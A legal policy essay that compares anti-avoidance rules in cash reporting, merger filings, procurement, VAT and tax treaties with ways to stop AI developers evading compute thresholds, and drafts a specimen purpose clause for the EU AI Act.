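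The statute then punished only those "willfully violating" the ban. By five votes to four, the court held that the government also had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Otherwise, Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority, the word "willfully" would add nothing. She also thought people could structure for reasons that were not obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to defeat a report already knows that the law regulates such transactions.

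According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the ruling because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the ban, and people already convicted asked the courts to reopen their cases. Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994, within nine months of the ruling. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant knew about the bank's duty and acted to evade it.

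This made purpose easier to prove, and the IRS came to infer it from deposit patterns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a sample of civil seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Investigators usually seized the money before interviewing the owner. Of the 278 investigations where the auditors could trace the money's source, 252 involved legal funds, mostly from cash-heavy businesses. In 231 of these, the auditors found no tax offence either, and the government kept $17.1 million. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered the explanation.

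In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in the next, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. The audit covered only civil seizures, so it can't show how many drug dealers the ban on structuring deterred. But it does show how a purpose test can fail in practice. Although the law required proof of intent, a pattern of deposits was enough for a seizure warrant, and few owners contested the seizure all the way to a judgment.

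The age of the threshold probably made this worse. Inflation has reduced $10,000 to about an eighth of its value in the early 1970s, so restaurants and petrol stations now reach the threshold in the ordinary course of business. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, and an official audit in 2024 found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports, according to a letter from members of Congress summarised by Orrick (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that the Treasury was considering a higher threshold in September 2026.

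The Treasury sets the figure by regulation and can also lower it for particular places. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that, until March 2027, requires money-transfer and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order also invites them to report customers who seem to be splitting payments to stay under $1,000, since people can try to avoid the lower threshold too.

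### Purpose and substance: merger filings

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify the US antitrust agencies before completing a large acquisition. In 1988, when the main threshold was $15 million, the agencies brought cases against investors who had used an investment bank to buy shares for them. The rules did not add the investor's and the bank's purchases together because the two were legally separate, but the investor could later buy the bank's shares at an agreed price. The agencies argued that the bank was only the investor's agent. One of the investors, Donald Trump, paid $750,000 to settle.

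The agencies relied on rule 801.90, which HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reproduces in full. It covers any transaction or device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply". The agencies disregard the device and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the transaction. They therefore need both an intent to avoid filing and an underlying deal that required one.

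In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, $200,000 below the threshold. A new partnership between Beazer and two financial institutions then bought more Koppers shares. No partner held half of the partnership, so under the rules it had no parent, and it was too new to have a balance sheet that could meet the size test. Beazer later took over the institutions' shares under terms agreed in advance. It paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

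Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business in 2016 was a larger version of the same technique. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left no time to wait for clearance. It sold Canon one non-voting share and options over the rest for $6.1 billion, and a specially created company held the few voting shares until Canon had filed. The agencies said that Canon bore all the risk and this company bore none. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty in 2019, together less than 0.1% of the price. Their eventual filing made no difference, because staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which administers the rule, treat a device that only delays a filing in the same way as one that prevents it.

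How far the rule extends beyond such cases is disputed. In the FTC staff's view, it applies if the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing, even if the deal as a whole has a legitimate business reason. Toshiba did need cash, but the structure met that need only by delaying the filing. An incidental effect on filing does not trigger the rule if the parties chose the structure for an unrelated reason, such as a tax saving.

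HSF Kramer's article argues that this is too simple. It says that two parties who price a deal just under the threshold expressly to avoid filing have broken no rule, because nobody has bought more than the threshold amount. It takes the same view of a company set up to avoid having a parent, in which two buyers hold 49% each and an unrelated third party holds 2%, unless the buyers have arranged to remove the third party later. Under the staff's test, that company looks like a device, because its benefit comes from not filing. The law firm relies on the second half of the rule, which requires the substance to differ from the form, and that seems the better reading of the text.

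In February 2026 three US senators wrote to the antitrust agencies about six deals involving large technology companies, implying that the deals' structures might violate rule 801.90. One was Nvidia's December 2025 deal with the chip designer Groq, in which Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its key staff. Neither step requires a filing. HSF Kramer's article argues that rule 801.90 does not apply, because Groq stayed in business, nobody acted as a hidden agent, and no later step will turn the licence into a purchase.

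The cases against the 1988 investors, Beazer, Canon and Toshiba all settled, so none produced a contested judgment on where lawful structuring ends and avoidance begins. HSF Kramer's article calls enforcement sporadic. In 2003, FTC staff said that special dividends, which a company can pay out before a sale to lower its price, were never an avoidance device, but they later abandoned that position.

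### Means and effect: online platforms and public contracts

The Digital Markets Act's user thresholds apply to each service separately, so a company could try to stay below them by dividing a service in two. Article 13(1), as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention*, forbids this "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means", but only if the company splits the service "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. This purpose is easier to establish than the intent required in Ratzlaf. The Commission can demand any information it needs as soon as it suspects a split, and can designate the company despite the split.

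No designation so far appears to rest on Article 13(1). The Commission has dealt with splitting at an earlier step, when it decides what counts as one service. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one browser because people use all three for the same purpose. But it accepted that the iPad's operating system was separate from the iPhone's, so it had to use the longer procedure to designate iPadOS.

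EU procurement law has changed its test for illegal splitting from purpose to effect. Public bodies must advertise contracts across the EU above certain values, currently €5,404,000 for building works and €140,000 for most purchases by central government. The 1993 directive on public works prohibited splitting a contract "with the intention of avoiding" its rules. Directive 2014/24, now in force, prohibits subdividing a procurement "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the directive, unless objective reasons justify it. An authority that challenges a split therefore no longer has to show why the public body did it, and the public body has to justify the split.

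The courts had been moving this way before the wording changed. In *Commission v France* (2000), several groups of municipalities in the Vendée awarded separate contracts for work on local electricity networks. The Court of Justice asked whether the results served one economic and technical function, and held that the number of contracting bodies did not matter. It counted the electricity contracts together but left out street lighting, which had a different function. In *Commission v Germany* (2012), the town of Niedernhausen hired the same engineers to plan the renovation of a public hall in stages. Germany cited the town's budget, but the court treated the planning as a single contract because every stage served the same renovation.

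The directive also lets a public body leave individual lots out of the EU procedure if each is worth less than €1 million for works, or €80,000 for supplies and services, and if together they make up no more than 20% of the whole project's value. Without the 20% limit, a body could cut an entire project into exempt lots.

An effect test does not stop public bodies from aiming below a threshold. The economists Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold found that Czech contracts clustered just under national thresholds above which officials lost some of their freedom to choose bidders. Those thresholds are lower than the EU's. A cluster can also include contracts that officials did not split but estimated at a low value, and no rule on splitting would catch those.

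### Links between the parts: British VAT

A British business must register for VAT once its taxable turnover passes £90,000 in twelve months. This gives owners a reason to run several small businesses instead of one large one. TaxationWeb's *Separation of Business Activities* describes a group of laundrettes in which each shop traded below the threshold, so none paid VAT.

Since 1986 the tax authority has been able to direct that such businesses count as a single taxable person. At first it had to show that avoiding registration was the main reason, or one of the main reasons, for running them separately. An owner could answer that a relative wanted independence or that each shop needed its own manager, and the authority then had to argue about the family's intentions. Parliament removed this condition in March 1997. The authority can now issue directions to prevent an "artificial separation"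 that results in avoidance, whatever anyone intended. It looks at the links between the businesses to decide whether a separation is artificial.

HMRC's *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation* lists three conditions for a direction. The person must make taxable supplies, these must form part of wider activities carried on with others, and the activities together must be large enough to require registration. It also lists the financial, economic and organisational links to consider, which typically include money passing between the businesses, the same customers, and shared premises, staff or equipment.

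Suppose a husband takes £60,000 a year from cutting hair and his wife takes £50,000 from beauty treatments in the same shop, so their total of £110,000 passes the threshold. A direction is likely if they share a receptionist, a till and a lease, but much less likely if she rents a room at a market price, keeps her own books and finds her own clients. According to BAILII (2006), a database of British judgments, a couple with a hair and beauty salon received such a direction on 11 July 2005, requiring registration from 10 August.

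Monahans' *VAT & Disaggregation* (2019) explains that a direction applies only from a current or future date, but if HMRC shows that one person ran both trades all along, it can backdate the registration by up to 20 years. A direction resembles the European Commission's designation of an AI model below the compute threshold, while a backdated registration resembles its treatment of a provider that should have notified. Because a direction creates no VAT bill for past years, Parliament could more easily do without proof of motive.

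Owners can appeal, but the tribunal considers only whether HMRC could reasonably have been satisfied that there were grounds for the direction. An appeal failed on this test in *Venuebest Limited v The Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2004, BAILII). HMRC also looks for splits when a business leaves the system. HMRC's *Cancellation in particular cases* tells staff who suspect that a fall in turnover comes from an artificial split not to cancel the registration until someone has investigated.

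British businesses still cluster just below the VAT threshold. Some may have split, but others turn away work or leave sales out of their books, and a test for links between businesses prevents neither. The test mainly burdens relatives and business partners who run separate trades, because they have to keep those trades visibly apart.

### Arithmetic: construction sites

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign builder's profits from a construction site only if the work lasts longer than a set period, which is 12 months in the OECD's model treaty. A builder with a 22-month project could sign a contract for the first 11 months and have a subsidiary sign one for the rest.

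Article 14 of the OECD's 2017 multilateral convention, which amends many existing treaties at once, addresses this by combining the time that closely related companies spend at a site. If one company works there for more than 30 days, the tax authority adds the time the others spend there on connected activities, as long as each of their periods also exceeds 30 days. Companies are closely related if one controls the other or the same persons control both, and a stake of more than 50% is always enough. In the 22-month project, the authority adds the two 11-month periods, and the total exceeds the limit.

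The OECD's commentary on its model treaty uses the same facts to illustrate the principal purpose test. The authority would probably succeed under that test because the subsidiary was newly formed and the parent had guaranteed its work. The builder could still respond with evidence of other reasons for the second contract, whereas Article 14 applies regardless of the builder's reasons.

Deciding whether activities are "connected" still takes some judgment. The commentary suggests asking whether the contracts are with the same customer, whether one follows logically from another, whether the work is similar and whether the same employees do it. The 30-day minimum also leaves a gap. If the parent works for 11 months and six subsidiaries follow with 30 days each, the project lasts about 17 months but only 11 count. Procurement law closes the equivalent gap with its 20% limit, but the treaty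 rule doesn't cap the total time it ignores, so a tax authority would have to rely on the purpose test.

Article 14 is optional, and many signatories to the convention opted out of it. It seems to have produced little case law, possibly because the calculation leaves little to dispute or because few treaties contain the article.

### The equivalents for training runs

Each type of rule could protect a compute threshold. The table gives one possible sentence for each, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

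| What the authority proves | Equivalent for training runs | Information the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | If a developer arranges training for the purpose of staying at or below 10^26 operations, the regulator shall disregard the arrangement and count the compute according to its substance. | Compute records for every run; budgets, training plans and internal messages that show why the developer chose the arrangement |
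| Effect | Nobody may divide the training of a model with the effect of keeping it at or below 10^26 operations, unless objective reasons justify the division. | Which weights each run started from, the compute of each run, and the developer's technical reasons for dividing them |
| Links | The regulator may direct that companies with close financial, economic and organisational links count as one developer from the date of the direction, if their combined training of a model exceeds 10^26 operations. | Ownership, funding and contracts; shared staff, chips, code and data; each company's compute |
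| Arithmetic | The compute that closely related companies use on connected training of one model counts as a single total, except for contributions below 10^24 operations that together make up less than 5% of it. | Each company's compute, an ownership chart, and the history of the weights |

Every method in the table requires compute records from companies that file nothing because they count themselves below the threshold. The cash rules avoid this problem because the customer's bank keeps the records and reports suspicious patterns, which happened 4.8 million times in 2025. For a developer that rents its chips, the nearest equivalent to the bank is the cloud company, which knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but not what it trained. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify such customers and assess whether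 they meant to train a covered model. None of the four enacted AI laws requires this, and a developer that owns its chips has no outside party with comparable records.

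## Would a purpose clause work for training compute?

### What the enacted laws already contain

None of the four enacted AI laws appears to have a general purpose clause for its compute threshold. The definitions in California's SB 53 (as reproduced by AGORA) and New York's law (in the State Senate's text) cover a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, but a developer's reasons for planning to use less are irrelevant. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only by frontier developers, so a company that stays below the threshold cannot breach this ban.

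The EU has an unwritten rule that comes closer. The Court of Justice treats the ban on abuse, which it applied to Halifax's VAT scheme, as a general principle of EU law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company collected an EU subsidy for exporting starch to Switzerland and immediately brought the starch back. The court held that an exporter can lose the subsidy if paying it would not serve the purpose of the rules and the exporter artificially created the conditions for receiving it. In *Cussens* (2017), a VAT case, the court held that authorities can apply the principle even where no national statute mentions abuse.

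The European Commission might therefore argue that the AI Act needs no purpose clause. But the court developed the principle mainly in cases where people claimed a benefit, such as a refund or a deduction. A developer below 10^25 FLOP claims no such benefit, so imposing new duties on it without a written basis would extend the principle considerably.

American judges could reach a similar result by interpretation, as they did in *Gregory v Helvering*. Pistillo and Villalobos thought judicial review might let courts fill gaps in the compute thresholds. In California, however, a developer could argue that the legislature meant the threshold to be final. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53's drafters responded to objections by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the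 bill covered.

### A specimen clause

The clause below would fit into the EU Act. The Parliament and the Council would have to enact it, because the Commission can change only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

> 1. This Article applies to an arrangement if:
>
> (a) because of it, no provider owes a duty under Article 52 or 55 for a model, or a provider owes the duty later;
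>
> (b) it has this result because computation that contributed to the model's capabilities was used for another run, model or dataset, or was carried out by another company;
>
> (c) it is reasonable to conclude from all the facts that this result was one of its main purposes; and
>
> (d) the result defeats the object of Article 51, which is to have providers assess the risks of the most capable models.
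>
> 2. The Commission may count that computation towards the model, treat several runs, models or companies as one, and decide on that basis who the provider is. The provider may contest the result under Article 52(2).
>
> 3. The duties apply from the Commission's decision or, if the provider did not disclose the arrangement beforehand, from the date the total passed 10^25 FLOP.
>
> 4. Training a model with less computation overall is not an arrangement under this Article.

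Paragraph 1(a) covers avoiding notification under Article 52 and the risk duties under Article 55. It also covers delaying them, because a model may be among the most advanced for less than a year, and a developer that postpones its duties by eight months has avoided them for most of that time.

The description of the arrangement in 1(b) distinguishes avoidance from efficiency. An engineer who discovers a method that needs half the compute has made the other half unnecessary. A developer who trains on its own published synthetic data, or has another company do part of the training, still benefits from the full amount of computation, but some of it falls outside the counting rules.

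The clause tests purpose using the "one of the main purposes" standard from Canadian and EU tax law. A stricter test, such as the "essential aim" test in *Halifax*, would almost never be met, since a developer can nearly always say it was trying to save money. The words "reasonable to conclude from all the facts" let the Commission rely on plans and budgets without an admission from the developer. Because the Commission expects an estimate before training starts, any developer near 10^25 FLOP will have discussed the threshold. This makes the standard easy to meet, so the clause's other conditions have to exclude the innocent cases.

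For the object of the law, in 1(d), the Commission should only have to show that the computation placed elsewhere made a real contribution to what the model can do. If it had to prove that the model matches the most advanced ones, the clause would add nothing, because the Commission could then simply designate the model. Once the Commission shows a real contribution, the total computation creates the usual presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider has to rebut. The clause would improve on designation by shifting the burden of proof and allowing the Commission to backdate the duties.

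Paragraph 2 only requires the computation to be counted again, and a provider whose model turns out to be weak can still leave the class. The dates in paragraph 3 give providers a reason to disclose, as Canada's tax rule does. If the duties always started with the decision, a provider that avoided them would face no consequences until the Commission finished its investigation.

### Four cases

The table shows how the clause would apply to four cases. In the last one, the original model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three companies in turn each add 30% of that amount, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

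| Case | Count under the Commission's guidelines | Computation placed elsewhere | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer cuts a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP to save money | 9.8 × 10^24 | None | Does not apply |
| A developer makes the same cut to escape notification, as its internal messages show | 9.8 × 10^24 | None | Does not apply |
| A developer distils a small model (4 × 10^24) from its own unreleased model (5 × 10^25) | 4 × 10^24, if the small model counts as new | 5 × 10^25 | Applies if the Commission can show the purpose |
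| Three companies each modify a model by 30% | 1.14 × 10^25, but none of the three is a provider | 5.4 × 10^24, in three companies | Applies if the companies planned the chain together |

The threshold allows a developer to cut its run to save money, which at the prices used earlier would be about $3 million out of $17 million. The specific rules may still affect the developer, because under the European Commission's guidelines the two-week deadline for notifying can start from an estimate made before training. If the developer had settled on 1.2 × 10^25 and reserved the chips more than two weeks before changing its mind, its notification was already overdue. The guidelines' passage on notification does not cover runs that a provider later scales down.

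The cut also leaves little room for further training. If the figure of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training, another 2 × 10^23 FLOP would bring the model to the 10^25 threshold. Meta used more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model. The Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

The developer that wrote "stay under 10^25 so we don't have to notify" has the same model and compute count as one that stayed under for other reasons. Its messages prove its purpose and may also show when it planned the larger run, which would help the Commission prove a late notification. But I doubt that it has abused anything, and neither its purpose nor its messages should change its duties.

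Cutting compute to stay below a threshold is arguably abuse, because the law aims at capability and the developer keeps nearly all of it. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, cutting compute by 18% raises the model's loss by only about 3%, a measurable difference but hardly enough to make a dangerous model safe. However, every model just below a threshold is nearly as capable as one just above it, including a model whose developer cut compute to save money. A clause that depended on purpose alone would regulate only one of two identical models because an email showed that its developer meant to avoid the law, and developers would soon stop putting that purpose in writing.

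The comparison with cash deposits also favours the developer. A customer who splits $19,800 into two deposits still puts $19,800 in the bank. This developer gave up the extra training, so it is more like someone who deposits $9,900 and has no more cash. If models of this size are dangerous, the Commission can lower the threshold or designate the model.

The answer changes if the developer cuts the counted run to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends the other 2.2 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data, which it publishes so that the annex excludes that compute. The model still benefits from all 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same messages would prove avoidance under the specimen clause. Without the clause, the Commission could only amend its annex for the future or try to designate the model.

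Specific rules cover part of the distillation case. The developer may have duties for the large model if a commercial product depends on it, and a small model cut down from the large model's weights probably counts as the same model. The American state laws also require large developers to publish how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a developer cannot quietly adopt a narrower test for its distilled model.

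The clause would add the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model to the small model's count only if the Commission could prove an avoidance purpose, which it usually could not. Developers have good reason to distil small models because they are cheaper to run and answer faster. A developer may also have held the large model back because it was too expensive to serve or too dangerous to release, and penalising such caution would be perverse. The Commission would have its best case against a developer that started the small model from random weights, at extra cost, after its lawyers explained that reusing the large model's weights would keep the small one in the strictest class. For ordinary distillation, the presumption of equal capabilities that Hacker and Holweg propose would work better, because the Commission would not have to prove why the developer distilled the model.

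In the chain of modifiers, each company stays below the one-third threshold. If the original provider commissioned the others, the specific rules are enough, because the others' work counts as the provider's. A purpose clause would help if the three companies planned the chain together for their shared benefit and none worked for another. It fails if the companies are unconnected. Each may have chosen 30% to avoid becoming a provider, but each did less work than the rule allows, and nobody arranged the chain. Only a rule that adds up successive modifications could cover that case.

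### Proving why a developer did something

A tax court often has to imagine what the taxpayer would have done without the scheme, which has caused much trouble in Australia. Developers of large models leave better evidence of this because, as Recital 112 of the AI Act notes, training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of compute. If a developer's March plan shows one run and its May plan divides the same work between two companies, the March plan shows what the developer would have done without the split, and the regulator only has to find out why the plan changed.

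This evidence won't exist if a developer takes legal advice before making any plans. Developers also change plans for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a model that stops improving, so a change alone proves little.

Avoidance is harder to distinguish from legitimate motives in AI training than in tax. Ms Gregory's six-day company had no use except to save tax, whereas almost anything that lowers counted compute also saves money, electricity or time. The most revealing arrangements are therefore those that cost more than the direct route. A developer that pays extra to train a small model from random weights, or gives competitors a valuable dataset, needs another explanation, which the regulator can test.

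A regulator would also lack a benchmark for a normal training run. Tax authorities can compare a payment between related companies with what unrelated companies would pay, or a deal's expected profit with its tax saving. But AI developers choose their own mix of pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, mostly in secret, and the mix changes within a year, so a regulator that called a training plan abnormal would have few others to compare it with.

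The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. The number has probably grown, but there are still few enough developers that a regulator can get to know each one and notice a sudden change in how it trains. Having few developers also means having few decided cases. The British panel on tax avoidance can publish anonymised opinions for advisers to learn from, but anyone in the AI industry could probably identify the developer in an anonymised opinion about a training run.

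Getting the relevant documents would also be difficult. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a formal request to a model provider must state its legal basis and purpose, and that the Commission may ask for information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A provider below the threshold has no obligations under Article 55, so it could refuse to hand over messages about why it stayed there. The specimen clause would need to include a separate power to request them.

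Regulators may also be unable to see the legal advice a developer received. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that confidentiality covers a company's correspondence with independent lawyers in the EU but not with its in-house lawyers. If the same distinction applies under the AI Act, developers will discuss thresholds with outside lawyers. American courts generally protect correspondence with both in-house and outside lawyers.

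### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the law professor Louis Kaplow, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder for people to predict and for courts to apply. Rules suit conduct that happens often and in similar ways, because one drafting effort settles many cases.

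A compute threshold is a rule and a purpose clause is a standard. Kaplow's reasoning seems to favor a standard for training runs near a threshold, because there are few each year, they differ a great deal, and a regulator that decides afterwards can use test results that weren't available when the run began. But the developer has to commit millions of dollars before it knows whether the clause covers its run. Kaplow also observed that a standard becomes more like a rule as precedents accumulate, but with so few cases this would take many years.

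David Weisbach, a tax scholar, gave a different reason for standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A rule can ignore unusual transactions as long as they stay rare. In tax they don't, because taxpayers rush to use any odd transaction that a rule treats too generously, and legislators respond by adding exceptions until the rule is very complicated. Backing the rule with an anti-abuse standard allows it to stay simple.

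The Commission's exclusion of public synthetic data does no harm until providers publish data in order to benefit from the exclusion. A purpose clause would let the Commission leave the exclusion as it is, instead of having to define whose data qualify, when they must have become public and how complete they must be.

The argument for a purpose clause is weaker in the EU than in tax law, because the Commission can rewrite its guidelines without a legislature. American state legislators need a new statute for every correction, so a purpose clause would be more useful to them, but their laws provide less support for one. A judge deciding whether an arrangement defeats the object of Article 51 can cite the EU's concern with capabilities at any level of compute, while a Californian judge would have to explain why the legislature removed smaller models from the bill.

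### Certainty and fair notice

EU law requires rules to be clear and their effects predictable, especially when they impose burdens. In *SIAT* (2012), the Court of Justice rejected a Belgian tax rule that denied companies a deduction for payments to suppliers in countries with an "appreciably more advantageous" tax regime, unless the companies proved that the payments were genuine and normal. The court found that nobody could determine the rule's scope precisely enough in advance. A developer could make the same objection to a purpose clause that depends on the "object of Article 51".

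The EU has nonetheless required every member state to apply a purpose test in corporate tax since 2019, so such tests are not unlawful in themselves. The Belgian rule started from the supplier's tax regime and could apply without any sign of abuse, whereas the specimen clause starts from computation that the developer knows it placed elsewhere and requires the Commission to show the developer's purpose. A written clause would also provide the clear legal basis that an authority needs under *Halifax* to impose a penalty.

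In the United States, the Constitution's due process guarantee lets courts strike down laws so vague that people cannot tell what they forbid. The leading case for businesses is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). The Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops that sold items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. It said the vagueness test is less strict for economic regulation because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and may be able to ask the authorities what it means. It also said that courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, and that a requirement of intent can reduce the problem, because a person who means to do the forbidden thing has some warning.

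All of this helps a purpose clause with civil penalties. The purpose clause in the American merger rules has also been in force for decades, though courts have decided few contested cases under it. Criminal penalties would be a mistake, since they would invite disputes over whether the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, the issue that got Mr Ratzlaf's conviction overturned. A regulator could still lose if it changed its interpretation without warning. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the agency had tightened its indecency policy only after the broadcasts. If a state decides for the first time that distillation can be avoidance, it should therefore apply that decision only to later models.

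Advance rulings would do most to reduce the uncertainty. A developer would describe its plan and receive a binding answer, say within 30 days, before it reserved its chips. The Commission's AI Office already encourages informal contact during training, but this contact is not binding. To ask for a ruling, the developer would have to disclose its compute estimate and training plan, which make up much of a notification. The regulator would therefore gain information it would otherwise lack about models just below the threshold, even when it ruled in the developer's favour.

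### Efficient training and the regulator's capacity

A purpose clause could discourage beneficial methods such as distillation, which gives customers cheaper models, and dataset sharing, which helps smaller developers. If a company feared that either might look like avoidance, it might train a larger model than it needs or keep its data private. Paragraph 4 of the specimen clause protects developers who use less computation, but not those who reuse earlier computation.

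Safe harbours, in which the regulator promises not to apply the purpose clause, could protect most developers who are not trying to avoid the law. One would cover any model whose total training compute stays below 10^25 FLOP even after including all the computation the clause could add. Another could cover a distilled model that scores far below its parent on agreed tests, because little of the parent's capability has passed to it. Regulators should keep the list short, because developers could design models to fall just within each safe harbour, and might neglect the tested skills to qualify.

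A more serious objection is that regulators may be unable to run such cases at all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the EU's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims, including those about compute. If the Commission cannot yet verify how much compute a provider used, it is poorly placed to investigate why the provider used that amount.

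An expert panel could do some of the work, as in British tax cases. The AI Act's existing scientific panel could judge whether a training plan had a technical reason. Its members would need access to trade secrets, however, and many people with recent experience of the largest runs work for the developers or their competitors. A few disclosed arrangements a year would be manageable, but a fully contested case about motive, with the provider's engineers testifying that the disputed method was better, could occupy much of the Commission's small evaluation unit for months.

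### Triggers based on capability or on the company

Purpose matters in a compute law only because the duties depend on a number that developers can influence. Some critics would change the trigger for the duties. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, and says it will keep looking for others. It already makes exceptions based on capability for the basic class of general-purpose models. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP qualifies in exceptional cases if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model above that figure does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech or play chess.

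A trigger based on capability would treat both developers who cut their runs the same way, and it would cover the distilled model if that model performed well enough. This matches Pistillo and Villalobos's fairness principle that models with the same capabilities should face the same rules, whatever technique produced them. But developers could manipulate the tests, as they could have under California's abandoned performance clause, or decline to test a model for a dangerous skill. In a 2024 paper on compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute as a first filter and then look at capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs.

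SB 53 contains a version of this second step. It requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. But those frameworks cover only models above 10^26 operations. California could require these companies to apply their thresholds to every model they train, including distilled ones, without extending the law to any new company. The companies would still write the thresholds themselves.

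*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger based on the company. A developer would owe duties because of its own characteristics, such as high spending on AI research and development, and the duties would cover its activities as a whole. It therefore could not avoid them by moving computation from one run, model or dataset to another. A company's total spending is also harder to disguise than the compute of one model, and auditors already examine it.

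SB 53 has a revenue test, but a rich developer can still escape the law by keeping all its models below 10^26 operations. If the law were triggered only by features of the company, the developer's reasons for reducing the compute in a training run would no longer matter.

Company triggers also have gaps. They would miss three small companies that modify a model in turn, and a small laboratory that distils a very capable model cheaply. Groups could divide their spending among subsidiaries or partners, so the law would again need rules on affiliates and on companies acting together. But legislators have long experience with such rules, and a regulator can apply them using ownership records and accounts, without reading anyone's messages.
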